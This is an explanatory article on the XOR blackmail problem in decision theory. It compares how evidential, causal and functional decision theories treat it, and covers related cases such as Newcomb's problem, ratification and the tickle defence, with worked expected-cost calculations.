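# XOR blackmail and refusing extortion as a policy

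## Background: scoring an act and choosing a policy

XOR blackmail is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose given its beliefs and desires. XOR, or "exclusive or", means that exactly one of two statements is true. In the problem, an honest and very accurate predictor sends the agent a letter asking for money, worded so that paying is a sign that the agent has escaped a large loss, although paying does nothing to prevent the loss. Agents who follow one well-known theory of rational choice pay, while those who follow its main rivals refuse. Their reasons for refusing bear on the older, more practical question of how to deal with extortionists whose threats are real, and whether it helps to be the kind of agent that never pays.

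Under each of the rival theories, an agent scores the available acts by expected utility and picks the one with the highest score. Utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. If she studies, she has no fun, and passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she doesn't study, she has fun, and passing is worth 5 and failing −2. Studying scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1 and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

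The student's case is uncontroversial because studying is both a sign that she will pass and a cause of her passing. People disagree about cases where an act is a sign of something it does not cause, because the act's score then depends heavily on which probabilities go into the average.

### Three formulas

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. In the notation of Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, lightly simplified, the score of an act is:

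EDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Here *a* is an act, *s* runs over the possible states of the world, u(a, s) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*, and P(s | a) is the probability you would give to *s* on learning that you had done *a*. Under this rule, you choose the act that would lead you to expect the best outcome if you learned you had done it.

Causal decision theory (CDT) changes one term.

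CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to effects. To work out P(s | do(a)), you set your act to *a* in your model of the world, follow the arrows from it to recalculate its effects, and leave everything else unchanged. You then choose the act that causes the best expected outcome. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* illustrates the difference between EDT and CDT with a standard pair of sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Anyone who knows that Kennedy was shot will accept "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, then somebody else did." But "If Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, somebody else *would have*" is true only if there was a conspiracy. EDT uses the first kind of supposition and CDT uses the second.

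Functional decision theory (FDT) is much newer. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set it out at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California. They keep the causal theorist's surgery on the model but perform it somewhere else:

FDT: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(my procedure outputs a)) × u(a, s)

The "procedure" is the whole computation that takes your beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Levinstein and Soares summarize the approach as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." You choose the output that gives the best outcome, counting its effects everywhere the procedure is run or accurately predicted.

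### Two calculators

Moving the surgery from the act to the procedure makes a difference only if the procedure runs in more than one place. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate how this can happen with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if you see 7336 on one display, you can be nearly sure the other shows it too. And if you imagine the sum having a different answer, you have to imagine both displays changing.

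They call this relation subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function when both compute it. Ordinary causation is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down whatever the calculator in Paris displays also depends on the sum. Mere correlation is not enough. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. A predictor with a good model of you is like the second calculator. Her model need not be perfect, since errors in it weaken the dependence without removing it.

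To use the FDT formula, you must ask what else would be different if your procedure gave an output that it mathematically does not give. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of such questions, and FDT's inventors admit this gap. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by assuming that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on its procedure. This is a fair assumption for a puzzle with a predictor, since the puzzle stipulates what the predictor is tracking. It would be a much bigger assumption about a negotiation between two strangers.

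### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Two boxes are in front of you. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take box B alone or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that you would take box B alone. She has already made her prediction and left. Each dollar is worth one unit of utility, and *p* is your probability that box B is full.

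| Theory | Take box B alone | Take both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 | Box B alone |
| CDT | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both boxes |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | Box B alone |

For the evidential agent, taking one box is strong evidence that box B is full. The causal agent reasons that the money is already in there or it isn't, so *p* stays the same whatever you do, and taking both boxes is worth an extra $1,000 for every value of *p*. The functional agent gets the same figures as the evidential agent, but for a different reason. When you imagine your procedure returning "both", you must also imagine the predictor's model of it returning "both", in which case box B is probably empty. No signal travels back in time, just as none travels between the calculators.

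Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether to take one box or both in Newcomb's problem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* repeats an argument from Nozick for taking both. Suppose a friend can see into box B. Whatever she sees, she will want you to take both boxes, so you know her advice without asking for it. One-boxers answer that people who reason this way end up with $1,000. Two-boxers reply that people in business class are also richer than people in economy, but that is no reason to expect an upgrade to make you rich.

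*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) points out that Newcomb's problem cannot by itself show what is wrong with EDT, because EDT and FDT agree on it. To separate the two theories, you need a correlation that does not come from something computing the agent's decision. Arbital's example is a parasite, toxoplasmosis, that makes infected people fonder of cats. (Scientists once believed this of the real parasite, but the finding may not have replicated.) A vet has certified the cat in front of you as free of infection. If you pet it, an onlooker will still think it 10% more likely that you already carry the parasite. The evidential agent therefore does not pet the cat. The causal and functional agents do, because whether they are infected does not depend on a model of anyone's decision.

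The same test can lead an FDT agent to take both boxes. Levinstein and Soares imagine a predictor who bases her forecast only on eye colour, having noticed that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. Her forecast does not depend on the output of your decision procedure, so FDT gives you no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

### Choosing before you look

In Newcomb's problem you learn nothing about box B before you choose, whereas a blackmail victim chooses after receiving the letter or threat. We need three more terms to describe how an observation affects a choice. Your *prior* is the set of probabilities you hold before the observations in question. *Updating* means revising those probabilities in response to an observation before you evaluate your acts. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each observation you might make, such as "take an umbrella if it is raining, otherwise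 leave it at home".

You will usually make the same choice whether you update on what you see and then pick the best act, or pick the best policy from your prior and then follow it given what you see. A version of Newcomb's problem due to Gary Drescher shows how the two methods can lead to different choices. Both boxes are now transparent. The predictor, still 99% accurate, puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that you will leave box A behind *on seeing both boxes full*. Suppose you see that both boxes are full.

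Suppose you update first, so you are certain that Box B holds $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,001,000 and taking only Box B is worth $1,000,000, so the causal agent takes both. The evidential agent does too, because taking both is now evidence that the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes, not that Box B is empty.

Now go back to the prior, before you have looked at anything. There are two things you might see and two things you might do about each, which makes four policies. The formulas that Yudkowsky and Soares give for this problem yield these values:

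| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take box B alone | Take box B alone | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take box B alone | $10,010 |

The policy in the top row is worth ninety times the one in the third row, which evidential and causal agents follow. Those agents almost always find box B empty, while the functional agent leaves the $1,000 behind and almost always finds the million.

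An FDT agent that sees a full box still acts on a calculation in which the box might be empty. It uses what it sees to identify the input to its decision procedure, rather than as a fact to condition on, and then asks what would follow if the procedure returned each possible act on that input. If the procedure returned "take both" on the input "full", the predictor would have foreseen this, and the agent would most likely be looking at an empty box.

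Evidential and causal agents rank the policies the same way. If warned in advance, either would bind itself to leaving box A behind, and Yudkowsky and Soares add that an evidential agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in box B. The theories disagree about whether that ranking should still govern the choice once the contents of box B are visible. Many philosophers think it should not. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review of the Yudkowsky and Soares paper, argues that taking both visible boxes is rational, even though most people who do so leave with $1,000.

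A story from the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure as the transparent boxes problem but a more realistic setting. You are dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy offers you a lift to the city if you will pay her $1,000 on arrival, though she cannot make you pay. Once you are in the city, paying gains you nothing. But if you would refuse to pay for that reason, she will almost certainly detect it and drive off without you. Readers who would take both transparent boxes often feel that they ought to pay the driver, and Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a sign that intuitions about such cases are unreliable.

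### Where updateless choice came from

The idea of choosing the policy rather than the act is older than FDT. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace it to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in his 1994 article "Assure and Threaten". Wei Dai gave it a computational form in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong. Dai's agent knows its own source code and receives some input. For each output it could return on that input, it considers the consequences in every program that runs its code or equivalent code. It never explicitly updates its probabilities, and the proposal came to be called updateless decision theory (UDT). Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, reached a similar rule within academic philosophy by considering agents who do badly because they cannot bind themselves in advance.

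In a later version of UDT the agent chooses a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the score of a policy *f* as:

UDT: EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

*E* ranges over the possible histories of the world, U(E) is the utility of a history, and M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives that history before receiving any input, assuming the agent follows policy *f*. The agent finds the best policy once, then looks up what it prescribes for the input received.

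Soares and Fallenstein describe UDT as a combination of two ideas. The agent chooses policies instead of acts, and it counts everything that logically depends on its algorithm. FDT grew out of the second idea. Yudkowsky and Soares's printed formula scores acts one at a time, but they say in a note that they prefer a version that scores policies. Arbital writes FDT in that form, which makes it updateless too, so it differs from UDT mainly in emphasis. Either idea can be used without the other. A causal theorist could choose policies from the prior while ignoring logical dependence, but Soares and Fallenstein show that such an agent would still give in to a blackmailer who had worked out its behaviour from an old copy of its source code.

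## The XOR letter and what each policy costs

You hear a rumour that your house has a terrible termite infestation, which would cost you $1,000,000. You don't know whether the rumour is true. A predictor who is greedy, accurate and well known for her honesty finds out, and drafts a letter asking you for $1,000. She explains in it that she knows whether you have termites, and that she has sent the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

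1. You have no termites, and you will pay the $1,000 when you get this letter.
2. You have termites, and you will not pay when you get this letter.

She then predicts what you would do on receiving the letter, and posts it only if one of the statements holds. You receive the letter and must decide whether to pay.

The two statements cannot both be true, so the condition is that either you will pay or you have termites, but not both. This is the "exclusive or" in the problem's name. The predictor did not bring the termites and cannot remove them; she controls only who gets a letter.

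### From a stock-trading AI to termites

Soares and Fallenstein devised the problem in 2014 and called it Evidential Blackmail. The victim is an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. There are rumours about the CEO of a company it has invested in. The system thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that forces the CEO to resign, in which case it expects to lose $150 million. An AI researcher known for her honesty has a copy of the system's source code, can predict its behaviour perfectly, and finds out whether there is a scandal. If there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse, she sends it a message asking for $100 million. The message describes this procedure but doesn't reveal which case applies. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a counterexample to EDT that would still work on an agent with full knowledge of its own motives, because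 defenders of EDT had used such self-knowledge to explain away earlier counterexamples.

In March 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the first version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The announcement, MIRI's *New paper*, introduced XOR blackmail as a "new decision problem". The name and the termite story were new, but the structure was three years old. Yudkowsky and Soares told the same story in their own 2017 paper and credited the problem to Soares and Fallenstein. The problem reached a wider philosophical audience in May 2020, when the *Journal of Philosophy* published a revised version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

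The researcher demands two-thirds of what the scandal would cost, whereas the predictor in the termite version asks for a thousandth of the damage. The termite version also gives no probability of an infestation, so anyone calculating a policy's cost has to supply one.

Yudkowsky has objected to the word "blackmail" in both names, because people normally use it for something else. An ordinary blackmailer threatens harm unless you pay, so paying her averts the harm. The termite predictor makes no such threat. Your house stays in the same condition if you throw her letter away, so paying her buys you only good news about it.

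### Four worlds, two at a time

To compare the two policies fairly, we have to start before the letter is sent. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares answers an anonymous correspondent who suspected that problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves, and who wanted this one worked out from the beginning with a definite probability of termites. Soares lists four possible worlds, in which you either get a letter or don't and either have termites or don't. If the predictor never makes a mistake, each policy rules out two of the four.

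| World | If your policy is to pay | If your policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, termites | Impossible | You lose $1,000,000 |
| Letter, no termites | You lose $1,000 | Impossible |
| No letter, termites | You lose $1,000,000 | Impossible |
| No letter, no termites | Impossible | You lose nothing |

In the payer's column, if there are termites, both of the predictor's statements are false, so she can't send the letter. If there are no termites, only the first statement is true, so she must send it. A payer therefore gets the letter only when the house has no termites. A refuser gets it only when the house has termites, because the second statement is true in that case and neither is true otherwise.

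Each policy leaves one world with termites and one without. Your policy has no influence on the insects, so the world with termites has the same probability in both columns. Call that probability, your prior for termites, *p*. The expected costs are then:

Paying: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

Refusing: p × $1,000,000

The million-dollar term is the same in both lines, so a policy of paying costs an extra (1 − p) × $1,000 on average, unless you were already certain of having termites. With a prior of 10%, paying costs $100,900 on average and refusing costs $100,000. Soares asks his correspondent whether they would give $1,000 to make sure that the letter arrives only when they have no termites. There is no reason to do so, because the policy changes which houses get the letter but not how likely the damage is.

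In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares put the payer's loss at $1,001,000 when there are termites, which includes the $1,000 payment even though she gets no letter in that case. This overstates the expected cost of paying by p × $1,000, or $100 if the prior probability of termites, p, is 10%, but it doesn't change the ranking of the two policies.

At these prices you might wonder whether the matter is worth a paper, since the payer is less than 1% worse off than the refuser. The original version is much harsher. For the stock-trading system:

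Paying: 0.004 × $150 million + 0.996 × $100 million = $100.2 million

Refusing: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

A policy of paying costs 167 times as much as a policy of refusing. A system that pays turns a small risk of scandal, with an expected cost of $600,000, into a nearly certain loss of $100 million. The difference between the policies is the size of the demand multiplied by the chance that there was no scandal, so it doesn't depend on how much a scandal would cost.

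### Predictors who make mistakes

Nobody predicts perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares assume an infallible predictor only to simplify the exposition, and they leave the fallible case as an exercise, which goes as follows.

Suppose the predictor always knows whether you have termites but forecasts your response correctly only with probability *q*, regardless of your policy or whether you have termites. She follows the same rule as before, but uses her forecast in place of your actual response. Some of her letters will now be false, so to stay honest she can claim only that she *predicts* that exactly one of the statements is true.

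If your policy is to pay, you can now get a letter in two ways. You may have no termites and she forecasts you correctly, which has probability (1 − p) × q. Or you may have termites and she wrongly expects you to refuse, which has probability p × (1 − q). You pay $1,000 in both cases. So:

Paying: p × $1,000,000 + [(1 − p) × q + p × (1 − q)] × $1,000

Refusing: p × $1,000,000

The refuser's cost doesn't depend on *q*, because she never pays, however many letters she gets and however wrong they are. The expression in square brackets is the chance that a payer gets a letter, so it cannot be negative. Refusing is therefore the better policy at every level of accuracy, even against a predictor who is usually wrong. The two policies tie only when a payer never gets a letter, such as when the predictor is perfect and the house is certain to have termites.

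Here are some values for a prior of 10%. The last two columns give the probability of termites once a letter has arrived.

| Accuracy | Chance a payer gets a letter | Extra cost of paying | Termites, if a payer gets a letter | Termites, if a refuser gets a letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | $900 | 0% | 100% |
| 99% | 89.2% | $892 | 0.1% | 91.7% |
| 75% | 70% | $700 | 3.6% | 25% |
| 51% | 50.8% | $508 | 9.6% | 10.4% |
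| 0% | 10% | $100 | 100% | 0% |

A payer does better here against a less accurate predictor, because a predictor that makes more mistakes sends fewer letters to sound houses, and most houses are sound.

Soares tells his correspondent that the problem still works if the predictor is right 99% of the time, and probably even at 51% if termites cost enough compared with the demand. For the problem to work, paying has to remain tempting once you hold the letter, and in the 51% row it does. The last two columns there differ by only about 0.72 percentage points, but on a $1,000,000 loss that is about $7,200, so someone who judges acts by what they indicate would still think paying $1,000 was worthwhile.

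### Tossing a coin

A mixed policy, in which you toss a weighted coin on receiving a letter and pay with probability *x*, might do better than either pure policy. That depends on whether the predictor can foresee how the coin will land.

If she can, then for her purposes you are simply a payer on some occasions and a refuser on others, and your expected cost lies between the two:

Cost: p × $1,000,000 + x × (1 − p) × $1,000

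In *XOR Blackmail*, a Harvard lecture, Melas Kyriazi (2023) works through a similar case. Removing the termites costs 100, the demand is 10, the chance of termites is 10%, and you toss a fair coin to decide whether to pay. Before any letter comes, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 if the coin has you pay and 0.1 × 100 = 10 if it has you refuse. Tossing the coin therefore costs 14.5 on average, which is worse than always refusing.

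You pay less on average if the predictor cannot foresee how your coin will land. Suppose she knows its weighting and makes her forecast by tossing her own coin with the same weighting. In the termite case, with a 10% prior and fair coins, she writes to half of the sound houses and half of the infested ones. You therefore get a letter half the time and pay on half of those occasions, or one time in four overall. That averages $250 in unnecessary spending, compared with $450 when she could foresee your coin.

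A quicker argument also shows that no cleverer scheme will help. Whatever you do, and however the predictor makes her forecasts, your expected cost is p × $1,000,000 plus $1,000 times the probability that you end up paying. You can't change the first part, and refusing every time reduces the second to zero, its minimum. This assumes only that your policy doesn't affect whether you have termites, which is built into the story.

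### What the sender gets out of it

An infallible predictor earns an average of (1 − p) × $1,000 from each payer she investigates. She does best with a disaster that is frightening but unlikely, because she can write to payers only when it has not happened. The stock-trading system is an ideal target because there is a 99.6% chance that the researcher can honestly send it the message and collect $100 million. Selling the system her information about the scandal would earn her far less. Even if an early warning let the system avoid the whole loss, the news would be worth at most 0.4% of $150 million, or $600,000, to a buyer who didn't yet know what it was.

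The termite predictor could demand far more than $1,000. An evidential agent who trusts her completely will pay any sum smaller than the damage, so a greedy predictor would ask for something like $999,000. With a 10% prior probability of termites, a policy of paying would cost an average of $999,100, while a policy of refusing would still cost $100,000.

The predictor earns nothing from refusers. She cannot honestly write to a refuser whose house has no termites, and writing to one whose house does only costs her a stamp. But she needs those letters in order to collect from everybody else, because they make refusing look like a sign of termites. If she wrote only to payers with sound houses, and everyone knew it, anyone who got a letter could conclude that the house was fine and keep the $1,000, since paying would no longer be a sign of anything.

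Those letters are also useful to the people who get them. A refuser who hears from an infallible predictor knows for certain that she has termites, without paying for an inspection. The calculations above leave out this benefit because they fix the damage at $1,000,000. If finding out early would save her $50,000, then at a 10% prior the warning is worth $5,000 to her on average, over five times the $900 she saves by not paying. A payer gets no such warning, since no letter comes when her house is infested. She could treat the lack of a letter as a warning if she knew that the predictor was looking into her house, but nothing in the story suggests she knows this before a letter arrives. The warning also becomes less reliable as the predictor does. At 99% accuracy a refuser with a letter should call an exterminator, while at 75% she has only a one-in-four chance of having termites.

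The letters reach such different houses that the policies look very different depending on whom you count. Imagine 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, all with a 10% chance of termites and all under investigation by an infallible predictor. On average:

| | 1,000 payers | 1,000 refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Letters sent | 900, all to sound houses | 100, all to infested houses |
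| Loss per person with a letter | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Loss per person without a letter | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Loss per person overall | $100,900 | $100,000 |

Among people who receive a letter, those who pay are far better off. The same is true in Melas Kyriazi's example. Before any letter arrives, refusing has the lower expected loss, 10 against 19, but among people with a letter, a payer loses 10 and a refuser loses 100. The payers who lose 100 never get a letter, so an evidential agent who has just opened hers leaves them out of the comparison.

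## Why evidential reasoning pays, and the defences of it

An evidential agent who has opened the letter asks what she would expect to lose if she learned that she had paid, and what she would expect to lose if she learned that she had refused. She knows that exactly one of the predictor's two statements is true, so either supposition settles the state of her house:

P(termites | letter, pay) = 0, so paying costs $1,000

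P(termites | letter, refuse) = 1, so refusing costs $1,000,000

She pays because, as Yudkowsky puts it in *Termite dilemma*, paying is "better news about whether I have a termite infestation". Her prior has no effect on either figure. Even if she thought the rumour almost certainly false before the letter arrived, refusing after receiving it would still prove the rumour true.

The prior does matter if the predictor can be wrong. Suppose again that the predictor forecasts your response correctly with probability *q*, and that *p* is your prior for termites. Bayes' rule gives:

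P(termites | letter, pay) = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

P(termites | letter, refuse) = pq / [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)]

An evidential agent pays if the second probability exceeds the first by more than $1,000 / $1,000,000, or 0.001. When the prior p is 0.5, the two probabilities are 1 − q and q, so she pays whenever 2q − 1 > 0.001, that is, whenever the accuracy q is above 50.05%. When p is 0.1, the threshold is about 50.14%.

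The threshold is this low because the demand is tiny compared with the damage. Soares and Fallenstein's stock-trading system is much harder to exploit. The demand is two-thirds of what the scandal would cost, so the system pays only if a scandal is at least two-thirds likely given a refusal, up from a prior of 0.4%. For that, the researcher must be right about 99.8% of the time.

The system would still prefer not to receive the researcher's emails. Benya Fallenstein described the case in a forum post, *Exploiting EDT* (2014), and Abram Demski replied that a system warned of the scheme would send her emails to its spam folder. Its policy of paying the researcher costs it an extra $99.6 million on average, so it would spend up to that much on a reliable filter. Fallenstein compared this to a causal agent who, before Newcomb's predictor examines him, would willingly drink a potion that leaves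 him unable to lift more than one box.

### The tickle defence

EDT's defenders have a standard answer to cases where an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause. In the cat example, if the parasite works by making you fonder of cats, and you can feel how fond of them you are, you already have all the evidence of infection that petting one could give you. Your probability of infection is the same whether you pet the cat or not, so an evidential agent may as well pet it. The feeling *screens off* the act from the parasite. Ellery Eells developed this argument in the 1980s, and philosophers call it the tickle defence, after the twinge of desire you notice before you act.

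Fallenstein found the defence convincing for AI systems, which would know their own goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say it doesn't help "in the slightest" against the letter, because an evidential agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge. They don't argue the point at length, but it is easy to check for an infallible predictor. Let X be anything you know about your own beliefs, desires or habits. As long as X leaves some chance that you will refuse, P(termites | letter, refuse, X) is still 1. Given the letter, you refuse exactly when the house has termites, so no feeling can screen off the correlation.

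An evidential agent who knows that she always pays can infer that her house is sound as soon as she opens the letter. Oddly, she still pays, because if she refused, she could no longer conclude that the house is sound.

Whether the tickle defence works against a fallible predictor depends on how she makes her predictions. Suppose she works from a psychological profile of you and is right 99% of the time, and you know everything in the profile. Then you know what she predicted. If she predicted that you would pay, the letter means that you have no termites, and refusing won't change that. If she predicted that you would refuse, the letter means that you have termites, and paying won't help. An evidential agent keeps the $1,000 in both cases, so the tickle defence works here.

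This defence fails if the predictor runs your deliberation through to its end, because you can't tell partway through what she found at the end. Demski gets this result in his comments on Fallenstein's post. He imagines an agent with a "chicken rule", which makes it do something else if it can ever prove what it is going to do. Such an agent can't be sure that it will pay, but it is sure that the predictor forecast it correctly, so it pays. The forum post *Is EDT correct?* proposes that an agent whose impulses sometimes override its reasoning should see itself as choosing the conclusion of its reasoning rather than its final act. This would remove correlations that run through impulses, but a predictor who forecasts conclusions would still get her money.

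### Ratification

Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its classic formulation, proposed a different repair, which was to choose only *ratifiable* acts. An act is ratifiable if you would still prefer it supposing you had finally decided on it. The test relies on the possibility that you decide on one act but perform another by mistake. If you have decided to take one box in Newcomb's problem, the million is very probably there, and you would do better still by taking both boxes, so one-boxing fails the test and two-boxing passes.

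Yudkowsky and Soares accept that either defence can turn an evidential agent into a two-boxer, but they say that ratification can't save her from the letter, because "she pays up even if she knows she is going to pay up". Whether they are right depends on what the forecast follows if your decision and your act come apart:

| Your decision | If the forecast follows your final act | If the forecast follows your decision |
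|---|---|---|
| Pay | Refusing after all would mean termites, so you still want to pay | The house is sound whatever you do now, so you would rather refuse |
| Refuse | Paying after all would mean no termites, so you would rather pay | The house is infested whatever you do now, so you still want to refuse |

Paying is the only ratifiable option in the middle column, and refusing is the only one in the right-hand column. An infallible forecast of your act puts you in the middle column, where Yudkowsky and Soares are correct. But the predictor in their Newcomb's problem errs 1% of the time. If they allow the same sort of error here, and the forecast tracks decisions, an evidential agent who uses ratification will refuse.

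An evidential agent who uses either repair to justify refusing the letter's demand will, by the same reasoning, take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, yet the million dollars that one-boxers get is the strongest point in EDT's favour. Ratification can also leave an agent with no permissible option. In an old story, Death meets a man in Damascus and says he will come for him tomorrow, at the place listed in an infallible appointment book. If the man decides to stay in Damascus, he should expect Death there and would prefer to be in Aleppo, and if he decides on Aleppo, he would prefer Damascus. Isaacs and Levinstein are sceptical of ratification for this reason.

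Yudkowsky and Soares see one way for the evidential agent to avoid paying. If she is completely certain that she will refuse, the probability of paying is zero, and a probability conditional on an event of probability zero is undefined. She then can't calculate an expected value for paying, so she has none that could favour it over refusing. But someone else would have to work out the best act and convince her in advance that she will choose it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the philosopher James Joyce that a theory needing this help can't be the right account of rational choice.

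An evidential agent's expectations about her own choices can also harm her. In another of their examples, she can take $1 or $100, and there is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 medical check-up. If for some reason she expects to take the $1, she will regard taking the $100 as evidence that a ray has struck her. She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her expectation.

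### Lewis's ostrich and the red light

The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT endorses "an irrational policy of managing the news" and "commends the ostrich as rational". He had Newcomb's problem in mind. Isaacs and Levinstein accept the charge but think Newcomb's problem is the wrong case for it. They consider XOR blackmail better evidence, and Torture, a case they offered in 2024, better still.

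Kidnappers have put John in a cell and tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. John doesn't know how it landed. A light flashes in each of two rounds. After heads, it has a 90% chance of being green and a 10% chance of being red, and after tails the chances are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it will be red in any later round. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it. John is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round he is in.

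If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he does pay, the two lights must be either red then red or green then red. In the first case, the second light is rigged and gives him no evidence, so the chance of torture is 90%. In the second case, the two lights cancel out, so the chance is 50%. John can't tell which case he is in, so if he pays, his probability of torture is between 50% and 90%, which is lower than the 90% if he doesn't. An evidential agent therefore pays, even though the coin landed before he saw any light.

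It helps to count red lights. Imagine 200 captives who never pay and 200 who always do, with the coin landing heads for half of each group:

| | Never pay | Always pay |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights among the 100 who go free | 20 | 29 |
| Red lights among the 100 who face torture | 180 | 189 |
| Share of red lights that come before torture | 90% | 86.7% |

Paying turns nine green lights red in each half of the group. These extra red lights are meaningless, so a red light becomes weaker evidence that a captive faces torture, but the number of captives who face it stays the same. The difference of 3.3 percentage points is worth paying a dollar or two for to anyone who would give more than about $60 to avoid being tortured.

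Some philosophers would reject this counting because they hold that evidence about your own place in the world shouldn't change your beliefs about what the world is like. Their view comes up in the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about what to believe when you may wake more than once without remembering it, which resembles John's uncertainty about which round he is in. On this view, which Isaacs and Levinstein discuss as the Relevance Limiting Thesis, John learns from the light only that he sees red at least once. This is true of 19 in every 100 captives who go free and 99 in every 100 who face torture, whether or not they pay. His chance of torture is then 83.9% either way, so he keeps his dollar if he reasons evidentially.

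Most specialists reject the thesis, but Isaacs and Levinstein prefer not to depend on that. They add a second coin, which decides whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round. John now never has the same experience twice, so the thesis no longer applies. When he sees a dim red light, his probability of torture is about 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't. They say all the major theories of such beliefs agree on these figures.

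They also say that John would rather pay on every red light than follow a plan that distinguishes dim from bright. They leave out the calculation, which seems to give the opposite result. Suppose John sees a dim red light. If this is the second round, the first light was bright, so only his habit with bright lights can have rigged what he sees now. If he plans to pay on bright red and refuse on dim red, he gets the same 86.7% and saves a dollar. The repaired case therefore works only if John is sure that he treats all red lights alike. The original story includes this assumption, but the argument depends on it more once the lights look different.

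Isaacs and Levinstein prefer their case to XOR blackmail partly because it needs no exotic predictor. John only has to know what he would do if the same thing happened again, as people ordinarily do. (Readers who think that memory loss is itself a failure of rationality can give John a twin who makes the same choices.) John also tampers with the signal directly, whereas the termite owner only answers a letter. The tickle defence does not apply either, because what matters is John's actual choice, not any urge he notices beforehand. Isaacs and Levinstein concede that a ratification rule would plausibly change the verdict. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, had already attacked EDT in a similar way, using a version of Sleeping Beauty in which evidentialists accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss.

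Ahmed, EDT's most prominent defender, disputes what counts as behaving like an ostrich. He would keep the word for people who tamper with their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes them think everything is wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because learning that you had swallowed it would be good news only about your mood. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't want to argue over the definition. They also explain fairly why an evidentialist uses conditional probabilities. To estimate how well things will go if you do something, you consider only the worlds in which you do it, and the probability that the house is infested in those worlds is the probability of termites given your act. On this view, a payer is making her best estimate of what she will lose, not trying to cheer herself up.

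### Why ain'cha rich?

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Huw Price turned the taunt into an argument in 2012. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) sets it out. They argued that everyone can see in advance that one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse. Ahmed is very sure of the premise, and in a 2018 line that appears in the dialogue *Newcomb University*, he writes that one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us.

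In the termite case, the answer to the same question depends on which owners are counted. Of the earlier 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, 100 in each group have termites. Among owners who receive letters, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. Across all owners, payers lose $100.9 million in total and refusers lose $100 million.

An evidentialist will say that you should compare yourself only with other people who have letters, because they have the same evidence as you. The total for all owners includes 100 payers with ruined houses and no letter, and you know you aren't one of them. The standard argument for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem uses the same kind of comparison, since everyone who faces the boxes has the same evidence about them and the one-boxers are richer.

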